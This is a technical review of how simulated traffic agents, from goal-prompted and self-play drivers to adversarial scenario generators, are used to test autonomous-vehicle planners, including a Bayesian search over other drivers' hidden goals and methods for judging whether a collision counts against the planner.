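ProSim produces the policy tokens only once, at the start, so an agent can adjust its path when somebody gets in the way but can't give up its goal if a side street turns out to be blocked. Agents also plan one second at a time, so if another car brakes just after an update, the agent may not respond for most of a second. At 15 m/s, it covers up to 15 m in that time. This delay resembles a human reaction time, but it is a by-product of how the software divides up the scene.

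A goal prompt in ProSim also includes a time. For a car doing 15 m/s, a goal 120 m ahead in eight seconds means holding its speed, while a goal 60 m ahead in the same lane and the same time means slowing down a lot. The hidden goal may therefore be an intention to brake rather than a destination.

### Can one agent's goal reach another?

Goals are truly hidden only if an agent's policy token doesn't depend on anybody else's prompt. In simplified notation, ProSim builds the token of agent $i$ by adding up three parts:

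$$\pi_i = a_i + g_i + \ell_i$$

The first part, $a_i$, comes from the map and every agent's starting state, which any driver in the scene could observe. The second, $g_i$, comes only from the prompts for agent $i$. The third, $\ell_i$, matters only if the user also types a text description of the scene.

Goal prompts alone don't reveal one agent's goal to another. The policy network doesn't either, because it gives each agent only its own token. Another car's goal can influence an agent only by changing how that car moves.

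With a text prompt, by contrast, one agent's token can depend on another's goal. To compute $\ell_i$, ProSim gives a language model the text and $a_j+g_j$ for every agent $j$, and those sums already include the agents' goal prompts. Suppose a user gives car A a goal in a side street and types "let car B accelerate". The network that produces B's token has also received A's goal, so B might make room for the turn before A has slowed or signalled. Language models of this kind normally process a sequence from left to right, so goal information may leak only from agents earlier in the list to later ones, and from any agent that the text names.

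Mondelli and colleagues use only goal positions, and their scenes contain one simulated car besides the ego vehicle. According to ProSim's published design, that car has no access to the ego vehicle's goal, which supports their claim that no agent knows another's goal. Anyone can check whether a simulator leaks goals between agents by running a scene twice with the same random numbers and changing only one agent's goal. The other agents should behave identically in both runs until that agent moves differently.

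Belief errors can therefore occur in both the planner and the simulated driver, but they are visible only in the planner. The planner that Mondelli and colleagues tested assumes that other cars hold their lane and speed, and anyone can compare that assumption with what happened. The simulated driver's behavior is learned, so it contains no explicit assumption to check.

### Drivers trained against copies of themselves

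Agents can learn by *self-play* instead of by imitating people. They drive among copies of themselves, collecting rewards for reaching their goals and penalties for crashing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained their software this way for the equivalent of 1.6 billion km in a simulator called Gigaflow. One network controls every road user, from lorries to pedestrians, with up to 150 agents in each simulated world. Each agent gets its own goal and its own random reward weights for things like collisions, red lights and staying in lane, so some drive cautiously and a few go against the traffic. Agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby agents but not their goals or weights.

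This is close to Harsanyi's lottery, with each agent learning what works on average against the whole population. Nobody programs a prior, but the network learns something like one, because its behavior suits the mix of drivers it trained with. A simulated driver can meet an unusual driver, just as a human can, so belief errors occur in the simulated traffic as well as in the planner.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu in Estonia. The simulator drew each agent's collision penalty evenly between 0 and 1 and hid it from the other agents. Pairs in which both drivers had a penalty below 0.1 made up 1% of pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one such driver was involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs should include one. When one driver had a low penalty, it made little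 difference how careful the other was. This may be because the careful driver couldn't tell that the other had a low penalty, or because one driver can't prevent every crash alone. Showing the agents each other's penalties and counting the collisions again would help to separate the two explanations.

Many self-play agents also have no memory, so they can infer another driver's goal only from a single moment. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own goal and a snapshot of the road and traffic within 50 m. Such an agent can't distinguish a car passing through 13 m/s as it slows from 15 m/s from one cruising at 13 m/s, and that slowing was the crucial evidence in the left-turn example. Gigaflow's network keeps no memory either, and its agents don't receive each other's acceleration.

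Cornelisse and colleagues ran their agents in *GPUDrive* (2024), a fast simulator built partly for studying limited perception. In 10,000 scenes they hadn't trained on, the agents reached 99.8% of their goals, and 0.44% of the agents collided. This is a bit easier than it sounds, because each agent's goal is where the recorded human was at the end of the nine-second scene. Those humans almost never crashed, so the goals in a scene are nearly always compatible. Gigaflow instead picks goals at random across the map.

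The main problem with self-play is that agents can settle on customs that people don't share. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such customs "effective but alien driving conventions". Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters. Removing the stop lines from the agents' observations changed the outcome of only one encounter. Their agents had no reward for giving way at stop lines, and the networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, so Gigaflow may do better.

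A planner that expects the side-road car to wait would be right on most real roads but wrong in this traffic, so the test would record belief errors that the planner wouldn't make in the street. The usual remedy is to add human driving data. *SPACeR* (2025), for example, rewards self-play agents for resembling a large model trained on recordings. *SHRED* (2026) uses only self-play but gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate ways of choosing goals, whereas Gigaflow uses one method for all. Separate methods could matter for cases like Tempe, where the pedestrian's goal wasn't one that a vehicle would have.

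### Games fitted to real drivers

Researchers made up the preferences of the agents in the game-theoretic experiments. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates drivers' preferences from recordings of 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C. In a *differential game*, players choose continuous movements over time instead of picking from a few options. Each simulated driver has its own values for ten parameters, including a desired speed, a weight on avoiding predicted conflicts, and a delay of up to three seconds in perceiving what the others do.

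To find a Nash equilibrium, the solver uses every driver's destination and weights, so the simulated drivers plan as if they knew each other's private parameters. The delay can make them react late, but they can't mistake a car that is turning left for one going straight. Khakpour and colleagues state that they use the equilibrium to settle conflicts and don't claim that drivers solve games.

With ten numbers fitted to each vehicle, the simulated cars stayed within 1.00 m of the recorded positions on average. On 96 held-out vehicles, where the model was given only each car's route, the average error was 7.42 m. Some of that difference arises because the numbers were fitted to the same paths the model then reproduced. But it also suggests that knowing another driver's route helps rather little in predicting where the car will be at a given time, which a planner needs to know. The game still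 beat SUMO's rules by 3.61 m in cross-validation. It beat a version in which each driver planned independently by only 0.33 m, so modelling the drivers' reactions helped reliably but not much.

Safety was harder to calibrate. When Khakpour and colleagues simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, 43% ended in a collision. The recordings weren't enough to determine two of the ten parameters, the weights on conflicts and on steering, so the researchers set those using safety and comfort targets and increased the penalty for contact. Collisions then fell to zero. The collision rate in this simulator therefore mostly reflects the researchers' choice of settings.

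If an outside planner drove one of the cars (the ego vehicle), the solver would still need to assume a destination and weights for it. The other drivers would plan around those assumptions, so they would be wrong about the ego vehicle's goals but right about each other's.

Simulations that give drivers explicit beliefs, like those by Schumann and colleagues or by Soltanian and Zhang, avoid this problem. A researcher can log what each driver believed at each moment and check whether a collision followed from a wrong guess. But these models have so far handled only small scenes, with hand-set parameters or driver types taken from a known list.

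### Drivers who turn dangerous

Lu and colleagues start from the other end, with crashes. They train one model on ordinary driving and another on data from human accidents, and a switch $\gamma_t$ chooses between them at each moment:

$$p(S^{t+1:T}\mid \text{past}, M)\approx(1-\gamma_t)\,p_{\text{normal}}+\gamma_t\,p_{\text{risk}}$$

Here $S$ stands for the positions, headings and speeds of all agents, $M$ for the map, and $\gamma_t$ is either 0 or 1. When the software detects a risky situation, it sets $\gamma_t$ to 1 and adjusts the ordinary model until the model's predicted movements resemble the learned crash patterns.

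The crash model describes each situation by seven numbers, which cover one car's position, heading and speed relative to the automated vehicle, and the two cars' own speeds. None of them represents a driver's goals or beliefs. A driver who turned across traffic because of a false assumption could produce the same seven numbers as one who was looking at a phone. In the simulation, a driver becomes dangerous because the switch flips, regardless of what that driver expected. The planner may still fail to anticipate a hidden intention, but these agents can't show how a mutual misunderstanding develops.

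A simulation can also give a road user a hidden goal as a written instruction to a language model. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each controlled road user has a private description of who it is and what it wants. Every two seconds, the language model uses this description and the road user's surroundings to choose an action, such as getting into a car or changing lanes. In ten types of scene that the researchers could check automatically, the road users carried out the intended behaviour 89% of the time.

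Simulating live agents is slow. One set of scenes took 15.1 hours to run with them, while a different set with pre-generated movements took 1.5 hours. For the collision tests, Gu and colleagues therefore generated the controlled road users' movements in advance and replayed them for every planner. These road users have richer goals than those in an ordinary recording, but like recorded ones, they can't react to the planner, so they may walk into a car that has stopped for them.

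The table shows where a belief error can arise in a test with each kind of simulated driver.

| Simulated drivers | What they keep private | Where a belief error can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings, or rule-driven cars | Their future path | Planner only |
| ProSim with goal prompts | Goal position and time | Planner; also the drivers, but only as learned habits |
| Self-play agents | Goal, and sometimes preferences | Planner; also the drivers, but only as learned habits |
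| Agents with explicit beliefs | Goal or preference | Both, and researchers can measure it |
| Calibrated differential game | Nothing from each other | Planner; the drivers only about the ego vehicle |
| Crash-data agents | When they will turn dangerous | Planner; the drivers' risky behaviour comes from a switch |
| Language-model agents | Written instructions | Both when live, planner only when replayed |

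### How realistic are learned drivers?

Researchers usually judge realism by comparing simulated movements with recorded ones. Over eight seconds, ProSim's agents were on average about 0.95 m from the recorded positions without prompts and 0.39 m with goal prompts. Those goals came from the recordings, so the improvement shows that agents follow a goal and reach it much as the real driver did, but not that they would drive realistically towards a goal nobody in that scene had.

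Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge compares the distributions of simulated and recorded driving behavior, for example whether simulated cars brake as often and as hard as recorded ones. Higher scores are better. These scores are from the 2024 challenge, without prompts.

| Model | Overall | Speed and acceleration | Interactions | Use of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every car keeps its velocity | 0.399 | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.453 |
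| ProSim | 0.718 | 0.401 | 0.778 | 0.822 |
| SMART-large, a leading model | 0.756 | 0.477 | 0.799 | 0.862 |

ProSim does well on interactions but worse on speed and acceleration. Its designers attribute the weaker results to too little variety. This matters for testing planners because an unexpectedly hard or gentle stop might be exactly what makes a planner fail.

Traffic models can also score well despite producing collisions. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues report that two top models in the same challenge had collisions in 5–6% of scenes, although the recorded drivers had almost none. If a planner collides in 5% of tests against such traffic, the simulated traffic may be at fault in many of those collisions.

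Recordings only show how people responded to what the ego vehicle actually did, so there is nothing to compare the simulated reactions with if the planner stops on an empty road or squeezes into a gap that the original driver left alone. Models trained by plain imitation are also weakest in such cases. They learn to predict the next movement from recorded situations, and once a small error or an odd manoeuvre takes the scene away from those situations, their predictions get worse and the errors build up. This is called *covariate shift*. Zhang et al., in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, reduced it by letting the model drive during training while keeping it close to the recording. A model with 7 million parameters then outperformed one from the same family with 102 million. ProSim also trains on full eight-second runs of its own driving, which should help in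 the same way.

Self-play agents train on far stranger driving than any dataset contains, so they should cope better with an ego vehicle that behaves oddly, but they may react in ways that people wouldn't. Sisask and colleagues report that, on recorded Waymo scenes, Gigaflow's software was on average 5.9 m from where the human driver had been, and their own was 8.3 m away. These distances don't necessarily make the driving unrealistic, because they compare it with what one person did on one day, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues maintain that their agents look realistic when compared with human data. Still, people who want both lifelike habits and sensible reactions to strange behaviour currently have to combine self-play with training on recorded human driving.

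Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge that simulators trained on recordings reproduce likely behaviour well and unusual behaviour poorly. Their own test uses ProSim in conditions some way from its training data. They run it without further training on highway scenes converted from another map format, alongside a planner it never trained with, and they allow goals anywhere on the drivable road ahead of the simulated car. ProSim's published realism scores come from recorded Waymo scenes and, where they involve goals, from the drivers' actual goals.

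## How is a planner tested against the many goals other drivers might have?

Mondelli and colleagues run the same traffic scene many times, changing only the other car's goal, which the planner can't see. The map, the starting state of every car and the ego vehicle's goal stay fixed. If the planner crashes when the other car heads for one spot but not another, the new goal and the driving it produced account for the difference.

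Each run has four steps:

1. The search picks a goal position for the other car.
2. ProSim drives that car towards the goal while the planner drives the ego vehicle, and each keeps reacting to the other.
3. When the run ends, the software scores it by how close the cars came.
4. The search adds this score to the earlier ones and uses them all to pick the next goal.

The score is

$$g=-\min_{t}\,\min_{n}\,\lVert x^{E}_{t}-x^{n}_{t}\rVert$$

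where $x^{E}_{t}$ is the ego vehicle's position at time $t$ and $x^{n}_{t}$ is the position of another car, $n$. A run in which the cars never came closer than 4 m scores −4, and one in which they came within half a metre scores −0.5. The minus sign gives more dangerous runs higher scores, because the search looks for the highest one. Nobody can work out the score in advance, since it depends on how the planner and the simulated driver respond to each other. The method needs only the planner's chosen movements, so an outside tester could use it without seeing a company's code.

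Using goals keeps the problem small. An eight-second path with ten positions a second takes 160 numbers to describe, and most sets of 160 numbers describe paths no person would drive. A goal takes two numbers, and ProSim generates the rest of the path from what it learned about human driving. Mondelli and colleagues allow any goal on the drivable road ahead of the other car. Engineers could set other limits, from the goals of a law-abiding driver to any place the car could physically reach.

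### How the search picks the next goal

The simplest test would run the planner against goals spread evenly over the road, but each run takes time and most would be harmless. *Bayesian optimisation* uses the results so far to choose the next run. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes it as a method for problems in which a single evaluation takes minutes or hours.

The search needs an estimate of the score at goals it hasn't tried. Mondelli and colleagues get it from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model which assumes that nearby goals have similar scores. For every untried goal, the model gives an expected score, called the mean, and a measure of how far off that may be, called the uncertainty. After a single run with score $y$, they are

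$$\mu=m+\rho\,(y-m),\qquad \sigma=s\sqrt{1-\rho^{2}}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and uncertainty before any run, and $\rho$ is the similarity between the tried goal and the untried one, from 1 for the same spot to 0 for spots far apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $m$ is −5, $s$ is 2, and the run scores −2. A nearby goal with a similarity of 0.8 now has a mean of −2.6 and an uncertainty of 1.2. A distant goal with a similarity of 0.1 has a mean of −4.7 and an uncertainty still about 2. With more runs, the calculation also uses the similarity between every pair of tried goals.

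A formula called the kernel sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Mondelli and colleagues use a Matérn kernel, which allows the score to change fairly abruptly. That suits traffic, where moving a goal by a few metres may change whether the other car goes ahead of or behind the ego vehicle.

To choose the next goal, they use the *upper confidence bound*, a rule that Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed. It rates every goal by

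$$u=\mu+\kappa\,\sigma$$

and picks the highest. The weight $\kappa$ determines how much the search favours places it knows little about. Suppose the weight is 2. Goal A has an expected score of −3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, so it rates −2.6. Goal B has an expected score of −4.0 and an uncertainty of 1.0, so it rates −2.0, and the search tries B. Goal A will probably bring the cars closer together, but B's true score could be much higher than expected. If the run at B then scores −4.5, the mean and uncertainty around B both fall, and A probably comes next.

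With any weight below 1.25, the search would have tried A first. Mondelli and colleagues don't report the weight they used, even though a low weight could make a search stay near the first dangerous spot it found.

Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for many kinds of score, the average gap in score between the goals tried and the worst goal for the planner shrinks towards zero as the search goes on. This gives some reason to expect that a long search will find the worst goal, but it doesn't guarantee that 75 runs will find every dangerous goal, or that a planner that passes all 75 is safe.

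### Three starting positions, 75 goals each

In the experiment, the ego vehicle has to move one lane to the right on a highway with one other car nearby. Its planner uses *model predictive control*, which means that it plans a few seconds ahead, starts on the plan, and then repeatedly replans. Each time, it chooses the sequence of actions that reaches the goal fastest without hitting anyone.

Mondelli and colleagues placed the other car in front of the planner's car, to its front right or behind it. For each position, they compared 75 goals chosen by the search with 75 goals spread evenly over the same stretch of road. Besides collisions, they measured how much each car's path varied from run to run, to check that the search wasn't just repeating one crash. In the table, a higher variety figure means the paths were further apart.

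| Other car's start | Goals | Collisions | Average closest distance | Time to collision | Variety, other car | Variety, ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front | Evenly spread | 0% | 2.72 m | 0.84 s | 11.03 | 10.86 |
| In front | Searched | 16% | 1.91 m | 0.53 s | 12.15 | 10.73 |
| Front right | Evenly spread | 12% | 3.01 m | 1.34 s | 11.56 | 10.65 |
| Front right | Searched | 35% | 1.84 m | 0.66 s | 12.10 | 9.57 |
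| Behind | Evenly spread | 3% | 4.22 m | 1.39 s | 13.85 | 0.39 |
| Behind | Searched | 21% | 1.98 m | 0.63 s | 12.39 | 4.48 |

The percentages correspond to 54 collisions in 225 runs with searched goals and 11 in 225 runs with evenly spread goals. The search helped most when the other car was in front, where none of the 75 evenly spread goals led to a collision. Each of those goals represents a little over 1% of the area, so the dangerous part is probably no more than a few per cent of it. When the other car was at the front right, about one in eight evenly spread goals led to a collision, so an engineer would have found the problem quickly without the search.

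The collision counts overstate the advantage a little, because the search returns to dangerous areas it has already found. The 26 collisions at the front right may therefore amount to two or three different failures. The variety figures for the other car are about as high for the searched goals as for the spread ones, which is reassuring, but they cover all the runs and not just the crashes.

Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, also tested a model-predictive planner on a simple highway, but varied settings of the scene instead of another driver's goal. They first mapped the planner's failures by brute force and grouped them into clusters. They then used a more informative measure, the number of runs a Bayesian search needed to find at least one failure in every cluster. The search needed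 between a tenth and a hundredth as many runs as the brute-force method.

### What the crashes revealed

The crashes happened because the planner predicted that other cars would keep their lane and speed. The search found that if the other car started in front or to the front right and then braked, the planner would hit it from behind. The planner had steered towards the right lane without leaving enough room to react. Mondelli and colleagues give an animal running out in front of the other car as an example of why it might brake.

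When the other car started behind, the dangerous goals were in the right lane further ahead. To reach them, the simulated driver overtook and moved into the lane that the ego vehicle was also entering. The planner didn't account for cars behind it, which also explains the odd 0.39 in the table. With evenly spread goals, the ego vehicle drove almost the same path in every run, whatever the car behind it did. In the searched runs, the other car probably got in front more often, so the planner had to respond to it.

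The planner therefore made the belief error in these crashes by giving no probability to braking or a lane change.

Only the case with the car behind involves a mistake about where somebody was going. In the other two, the hidden goal was in effect an intention to brake. The search can find such goals because ProSim's goals include a time, which makes the test more useful. But only one of the three starting positions provides evidence that hidden *destinations* are a key source of hazards.

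An engineer who had read the planner's description could have predicted all of these crashes. It makes sense to test a search method first on a planner with obvious weaknesses, because a search that missed them would be worthless. But it is not yet known whether the search would find a weakness nobody suspected, for example in a planner that weighs several intentions at once.

The assumption is common. PDM-Closed, which won the 2023 planning challenge on the nuPlan benchmark, also predicts that other cars will keep a constant velocity.

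### Limits of the goal search

Mondelli and colleagues tested one planner with one other car in one simulator, and apparently ran each search once. A different weight or random start could change the percentages by several points. ProSim may also have caused some of the crashes, because it was simulating situations outside its training data.

The score does not measure how severe a crash is. A scrape at walking pace and a collision at 15 m/s both bring the distance between the cars close to zero, so the search ranks them about equally. Engineers could replace distance with time to collision or impact speed, and Mondelli and colleagues note that the method accepts other scores.

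Each additional car makes the search harder because its goal adds two more numbers. If 75 evenly spread goals cover one car, the same density requires 5,625 combinations for two cars and over 420,000 for three. Bayesian optimisation copes much better than an even spread, but Frazier says it works best in fewer than 20 dimensions, which allows at most nine other cars. Mondelli and colleagues argue that simple goals let the method scale to more agents. This is plausible for a handful of agents, but they tried only one.

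With only one car, however, a search may not be necessary. If a run takes a second or two, a few computers working in parallel can test thousands of goals across the road overnight, while this search must wait for each result before picking the next goal. Its advantage is clearest with slow, detailed simulators or several cars, but the experiment tested neither.

The test leaves out two kinds of misunderstanding. The simulated driver never changes its plan partway through, whereas some people did in the merging experiment by Siebinga and colleagues. The ego vehicle's goal never varies, so the test isn't designed to look for crashes in which the other driver misreads that goal, as the bus driver may have done in Mountain View.

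### Hostile drivers

Most automated tests are more direct and steer another car into the ego vehicle's path. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the main difficulty is finding situations that expose failures but could plausibly happen on a road. Three methods show how researchers have tried to do both.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) introduced the oldest, STRIVE. It starts from a recorded scene and uses a trained traffic model that compresses each car's next six seconds of movement into a short list of numbers. STRIVE changes these lists bit by bit so that some car gets closer to the ego vehicle. Lists typical of recorded traffic produce ordinary driving, so STRIVE penalises improbable ones. It relaxes the penalty for the car closest to causing a crash, because the training data contain no crashes and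 a strict penalty would make them very hard to produce.

A rule-based planner that crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes crashed in 27.4% of the altered ones. Rempe and colleagues then searched for a path that would have avoided each crash, and found one in 87% of cases. Many of the remaining problems arose because the planner could not change lanes.

Tuning the planner's settings on difficult scenes as well as ordinary ones cut its collision rate in new difficult scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. When the planner instead switched to a second group of settings whenever a trained classifier detected danger, the rates were 54.3% in difficult scenes and 4.6% in ordinary ones. Switching therefore kept most of the improvement in difficult scenes without raising the collision rate in ordinary ones.

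*Safe-Sim* (Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) uses a *diffusion model*, which produces a path by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in steps. At each step, Safe-Sim nudges the hostile car's path towards both the ego vehicle and the hostile car's own route, and away from other cars. Users can ask for a particular type of collision by starting from a rough path that would cause it. The cars in Safe-Sim make new plans twice a second as the ego vehicle moves, whereas STRIVE's cars follow the paths chosen for them.

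On nuScenes recordings with a rule-based planner, the hostile car hit the ego vehicle in 43.2% of scenes, compared with 36.4% for STRIVE. Across five planners, the collision rate ranged from 16% to 49%. In a separate comparison, removing the terms that keep the driving sensible raised the collision rate from 23.9% to 53.5%, but the hostile car also left the road more often, in 23.1% of scenes instead of 13.8%. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the hostile car sometimes hits a bystander before it reaches the ego vehicle.

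IntSim is the method closest to the goal search. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines a driver's intention as the position the driver wants to reach, as Mondelli and colleagues do. IntSim first estimates where the ego vehicle will go, based on its runs in ordinary traffic. It then computes a path for the hostile car that meets the ego vehicle along its route, stays on the road and keeps acceleration as close as possible to that of human drivers. IntSim keeps only the end point of that path, and a trained model drives the hostile car there more naturally.

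A comparison of different versions shows what each half contributes:

| Version of IntSim | Collisions | Off the road at any point in the path | Departure from human acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained driver, no hostile goal | 1.4% | 9.0% | 0.19 |
| Hostile path followed directly, no trained driver | 45.6% | 16.0% | 0.05 |
| Trained driver, crude hostile goal | 75.9% | 24.1% | 1.91 |
| Trained driver, calculated hostile goal (full method) | 40.6% | 10.4% | 0.10 |

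Changing only the goal, with the same trained driver, raised the collision rate from 1.4% to 40.6%. A crude goal, set on a straight line towards a point on the ego vehicle's expected path, caused far more collisions but made the other car drive absurdly. This is a risk for goal searches, because a trained driver will attempt even an unreasonable goal. These collision rates are higher than a real planner's would be, because the ego vehicle was a replayed recording that couldn't react. Against STRIVE's rule-based planner, IntSim and STRIVE caused collisions in similar shares of scenes (26.4% and 24.0%), but IntSim took about 1.2 seconds per simulation step and STRIVE took 27.

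Huang, Gao and colleagues also trained a planner on these encounters. The planner's collision rate fell from 34% to 26% in IntSim's own tests, and from 43% to 35% against CAT, another method of generating hostile traffic. In ordinary recorded traffic it fell only from 16% to 14%, while the planner left the road more often and completed slightly less of its route. They repeated the training only three times, and the results varied by several points between repeats, so the differences in ordinary traffic could be due to chance.

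### What the hostile car knows

These methods hide the other car's intention from the planner but leave the planner's intention visible to the other car, because a hostile car must estimate where the ego vehicle will be in order to hit it.

| Method | What it adjusts | What it uses about the ego vehicle's intended path |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | A compressed code for every car's movements | The path the planner takes in each trial |
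| Safe-Sim | The hostile car's path, as the model generates it | The planner's current plan |
| IntSim | The hostile car's goal | An estimate from earlier runs |
| Goal search with ProSim | The other car's goal | Nothing during the run, only the score afterwards |

In the goal search, the simulated driver wants to reach a place and tries not to crash on the way, so a collision happens, at least in principle, because two agents misjudged each other. A collision in the other tests is closer to a deliberate attack by the simulated driver. These attacks are good at exposing weak braking or a planner that can't swerve, but people seldom drive like that, and a planner might reasonably handle them worse than misunderstandings.

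Although the drivers aren't trying to cause a collision, the search picks the goals that lead to the closest passes, so its results describe the worst combination of goals it found.

### Tests from 2026

Newer tests have moved towards specifying what the other driver intends before the run starts. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a car and a manoeuvre together, using the road layout, the cars' positions and a catalogue of how real crashes begin. For example, only a car in the same lane can brake in front of the ego vehicle, and only one in a neighbouring lane can cut in. The choice and its timing then stay fixed, so if the ego vehicle brakes, the other car still cuts in on schedule, though it adjusts its exact path every half-second. Safe-Sim, by contrast, updates its starting paths during the run in response to the ego vehicle.

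Jing and colleagues compared the two methods using five planners on 200 scenes. The table shows how often the chosen car hit the ego vehicle and how often it hit somebody else.

| Recordings and planners | CrashDojo hits ego vehicle | Safe-Sim hits ego vehicle | CrashDojo hits others | Safe-Sim hits others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, learned planners | 34.5% | 34.5% | 10.5% | 20.0% |
| nuPlan, rule-based planners | 9.7% | 9.7% | 18.7% | 26.0% |
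| nuScenes, learned planners | 20.5% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| nuScenes, rule-based planners | 7.3% | 8.0% | 14.0% | 14.7% |

CrashDojo's cars were about as dangerous to the ego vehicle and usually less dangerous to bystanders, so fixing the intention in advance doesn't seem to weaken the test. Safe-Sim's 8% collision rate with rule-based planners on nuScenes is far below the 43% in its own evaluation on the same dataset. The two studies used different scenes, planners and ways of choosing the hostile car, so their collision rates can't be compared.

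In a further test with a learned planner, the car chosen by Jing and colleagues' full method hit the ego vehicle in 23.0% of runs. The rate fell to 9.0% when they switched off everything that pushed the chosen car towards a crash, and to 7.7% when they instead had the software pick the hostile car at random. For this planner, choosing the right car and manoeuvre therefore mattered as much as pushing the car towards a crash. With a simple car-following planner, picking the car at random produced nearly as many collisions as the full method, at 12.3% of runs against 14.7%.

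Other tests vary drivers' preferences instead of their destinations. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) trained one network to drive in many styles, using ten numbers to set its preferences. The network then produced aggressive, normal and cautious traffic, and the same planners were run in each. A planner gets no points for a run in which it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 1,000 recorded scenes chosen as highly interactive.

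| Planner | Car-following traffic | Copies of the self-play planner | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| Self-play planner | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 40.1 | 42.6 |
| Both combined | 57.1 | 74.0 | 53.2 | 47.0 | 39.1 | 44.9 |

Cautious traffic was the hardest for all three planners. Careful drivers who keep giving way can block the road, and PDM-Closed can't change lanes to get round them. A low score here often means the planner got stuck rather than crashed. Yet PDM-Closed scores 92 on the usual nuPlan test, so that test is a poor measure of how well it copes with other drivers' habits.

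The self-play planner had almost no collisions with copies of itself, but about ten times as many among car-following traffic, and the gap did not close after 100 billion training steps. Testing it only against copies of itself would not have revealed the higher collision rate.

*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) varies only when the vehicle arrives. Each simulated pedestrian has a fixed behavioural profile based on plausible human behaviour. For each pedestrian, a Bayesian search looks for the vehicle arrival time, between 6 and 18 seconds, that gives the shortest interval between one of them leaving the spot where their paths cross and the other reaching it. The study keeps cases with an interval under 1.5 seconds. The pedestrian never tries to get hit, so the danger comes from ordinary behaviour at a bad moment. According to the study, a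 plain grid search would also have worked, since only one number varies.

Rankings can also change when other drivers become difficult. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) tested two planners on 25 scenes in which another car cut in and braked. The planner that scored better on the standard benchmark lost more of its performance, and neither planner tried to steer round the other car. *WorldOcc* (2026) includes a planner without perception, which cannot react to other traffic. It scored 0.244 when the traffic replayed a recording, 0.241 when the traffic behaved normally and 0.065 when it was hostile. The benchmark therefore hardly penalised a planner for ignoring other traffic unless that traffic was hostile.

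In nearly all of these tests, one car causes the trouble. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), two cars narrow the ego vehicle's space at the same time until it collides or nearly does, in a place where it could get through in normal traffic. Neither car needs to do anything extreme. A search that varies one driver's goal at a time could miss such a case, so the goal search would have to vary both goals together, using four numbers instead of two.

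## When does a collision in such a test count against the planner?

A simulated collision counts against the planner if a careful driver would have avoided it and the other driver's behaviour was reasonably foreseeable. It doesn't count if nobody could have stopped in time, or if the simulated driver did something no real driver would do. How much it counts depends on how often the other driver's behaviour occurs on real roads.

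### Could a careful driver have avoided it?

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a test generator built around this question. At every step, CARS scores each nearby car on 13 measures, such as its distance and closing speed, and picks the one most likely to cause a conflict. The chosen car changed partway through in 12–16% of runs. A diffusion model drives the chosen car. It was trained first on recorded traffic, then with rewards for approaching and hitting the tested vehicle.

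After a collision, the software runs the scene again. The hostile car repeats its path exactly, but a simple model of a careful driver, the *reference driver*, replaces the planner. The reference driver steers along the path the planner took and can only slow down. If it doesn't collide, the original collision counts against the planner.

Of 408 collisions in nuScenes scenes, 88.7% counted against the planner. With two other reference drivers, the share was 79.7% and 97.1%. All three drivers could avoid 73.8% of the collisions, and none could avoid another 2.2%. The table compares CARS with three other generators, using the main reference driver. The last column is the average share of a run in which the hostile car moved more sharply than the researchers consider feasible.

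| Method | Collisions | Avoided by the reference driver | Infeasible movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | About 410 | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Safe-Sim | 29 | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Rule-based interception, modelled on CAT | About 570 | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 0.04% |

CARS has a large advantage, though Safe-Sim's figure is based on only 29 collisions, 13 of them avoidable. The published reward has no separate term for the reference driver, so the high share of avoidable collisions probably comes from the hostile car's gentler driving. Its strongest acceleration or braking in each run averaged 2.3 m/s², compared with 6.1 m/s² for STRIVE.

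STRIVE's 7.3% is far below the figure from Rempe and colleagues, who found an escape path for 87% of its crashes. The two results used different planners and different standards. Rempe and colleagues already knew how each crash happened and looked for any path that would have avoided it, including by steering. The reference driver has to brake in time without knowing what comes next. A crash that could have been avoided only by knowing in advance what would happen is weak evidence against a planner.

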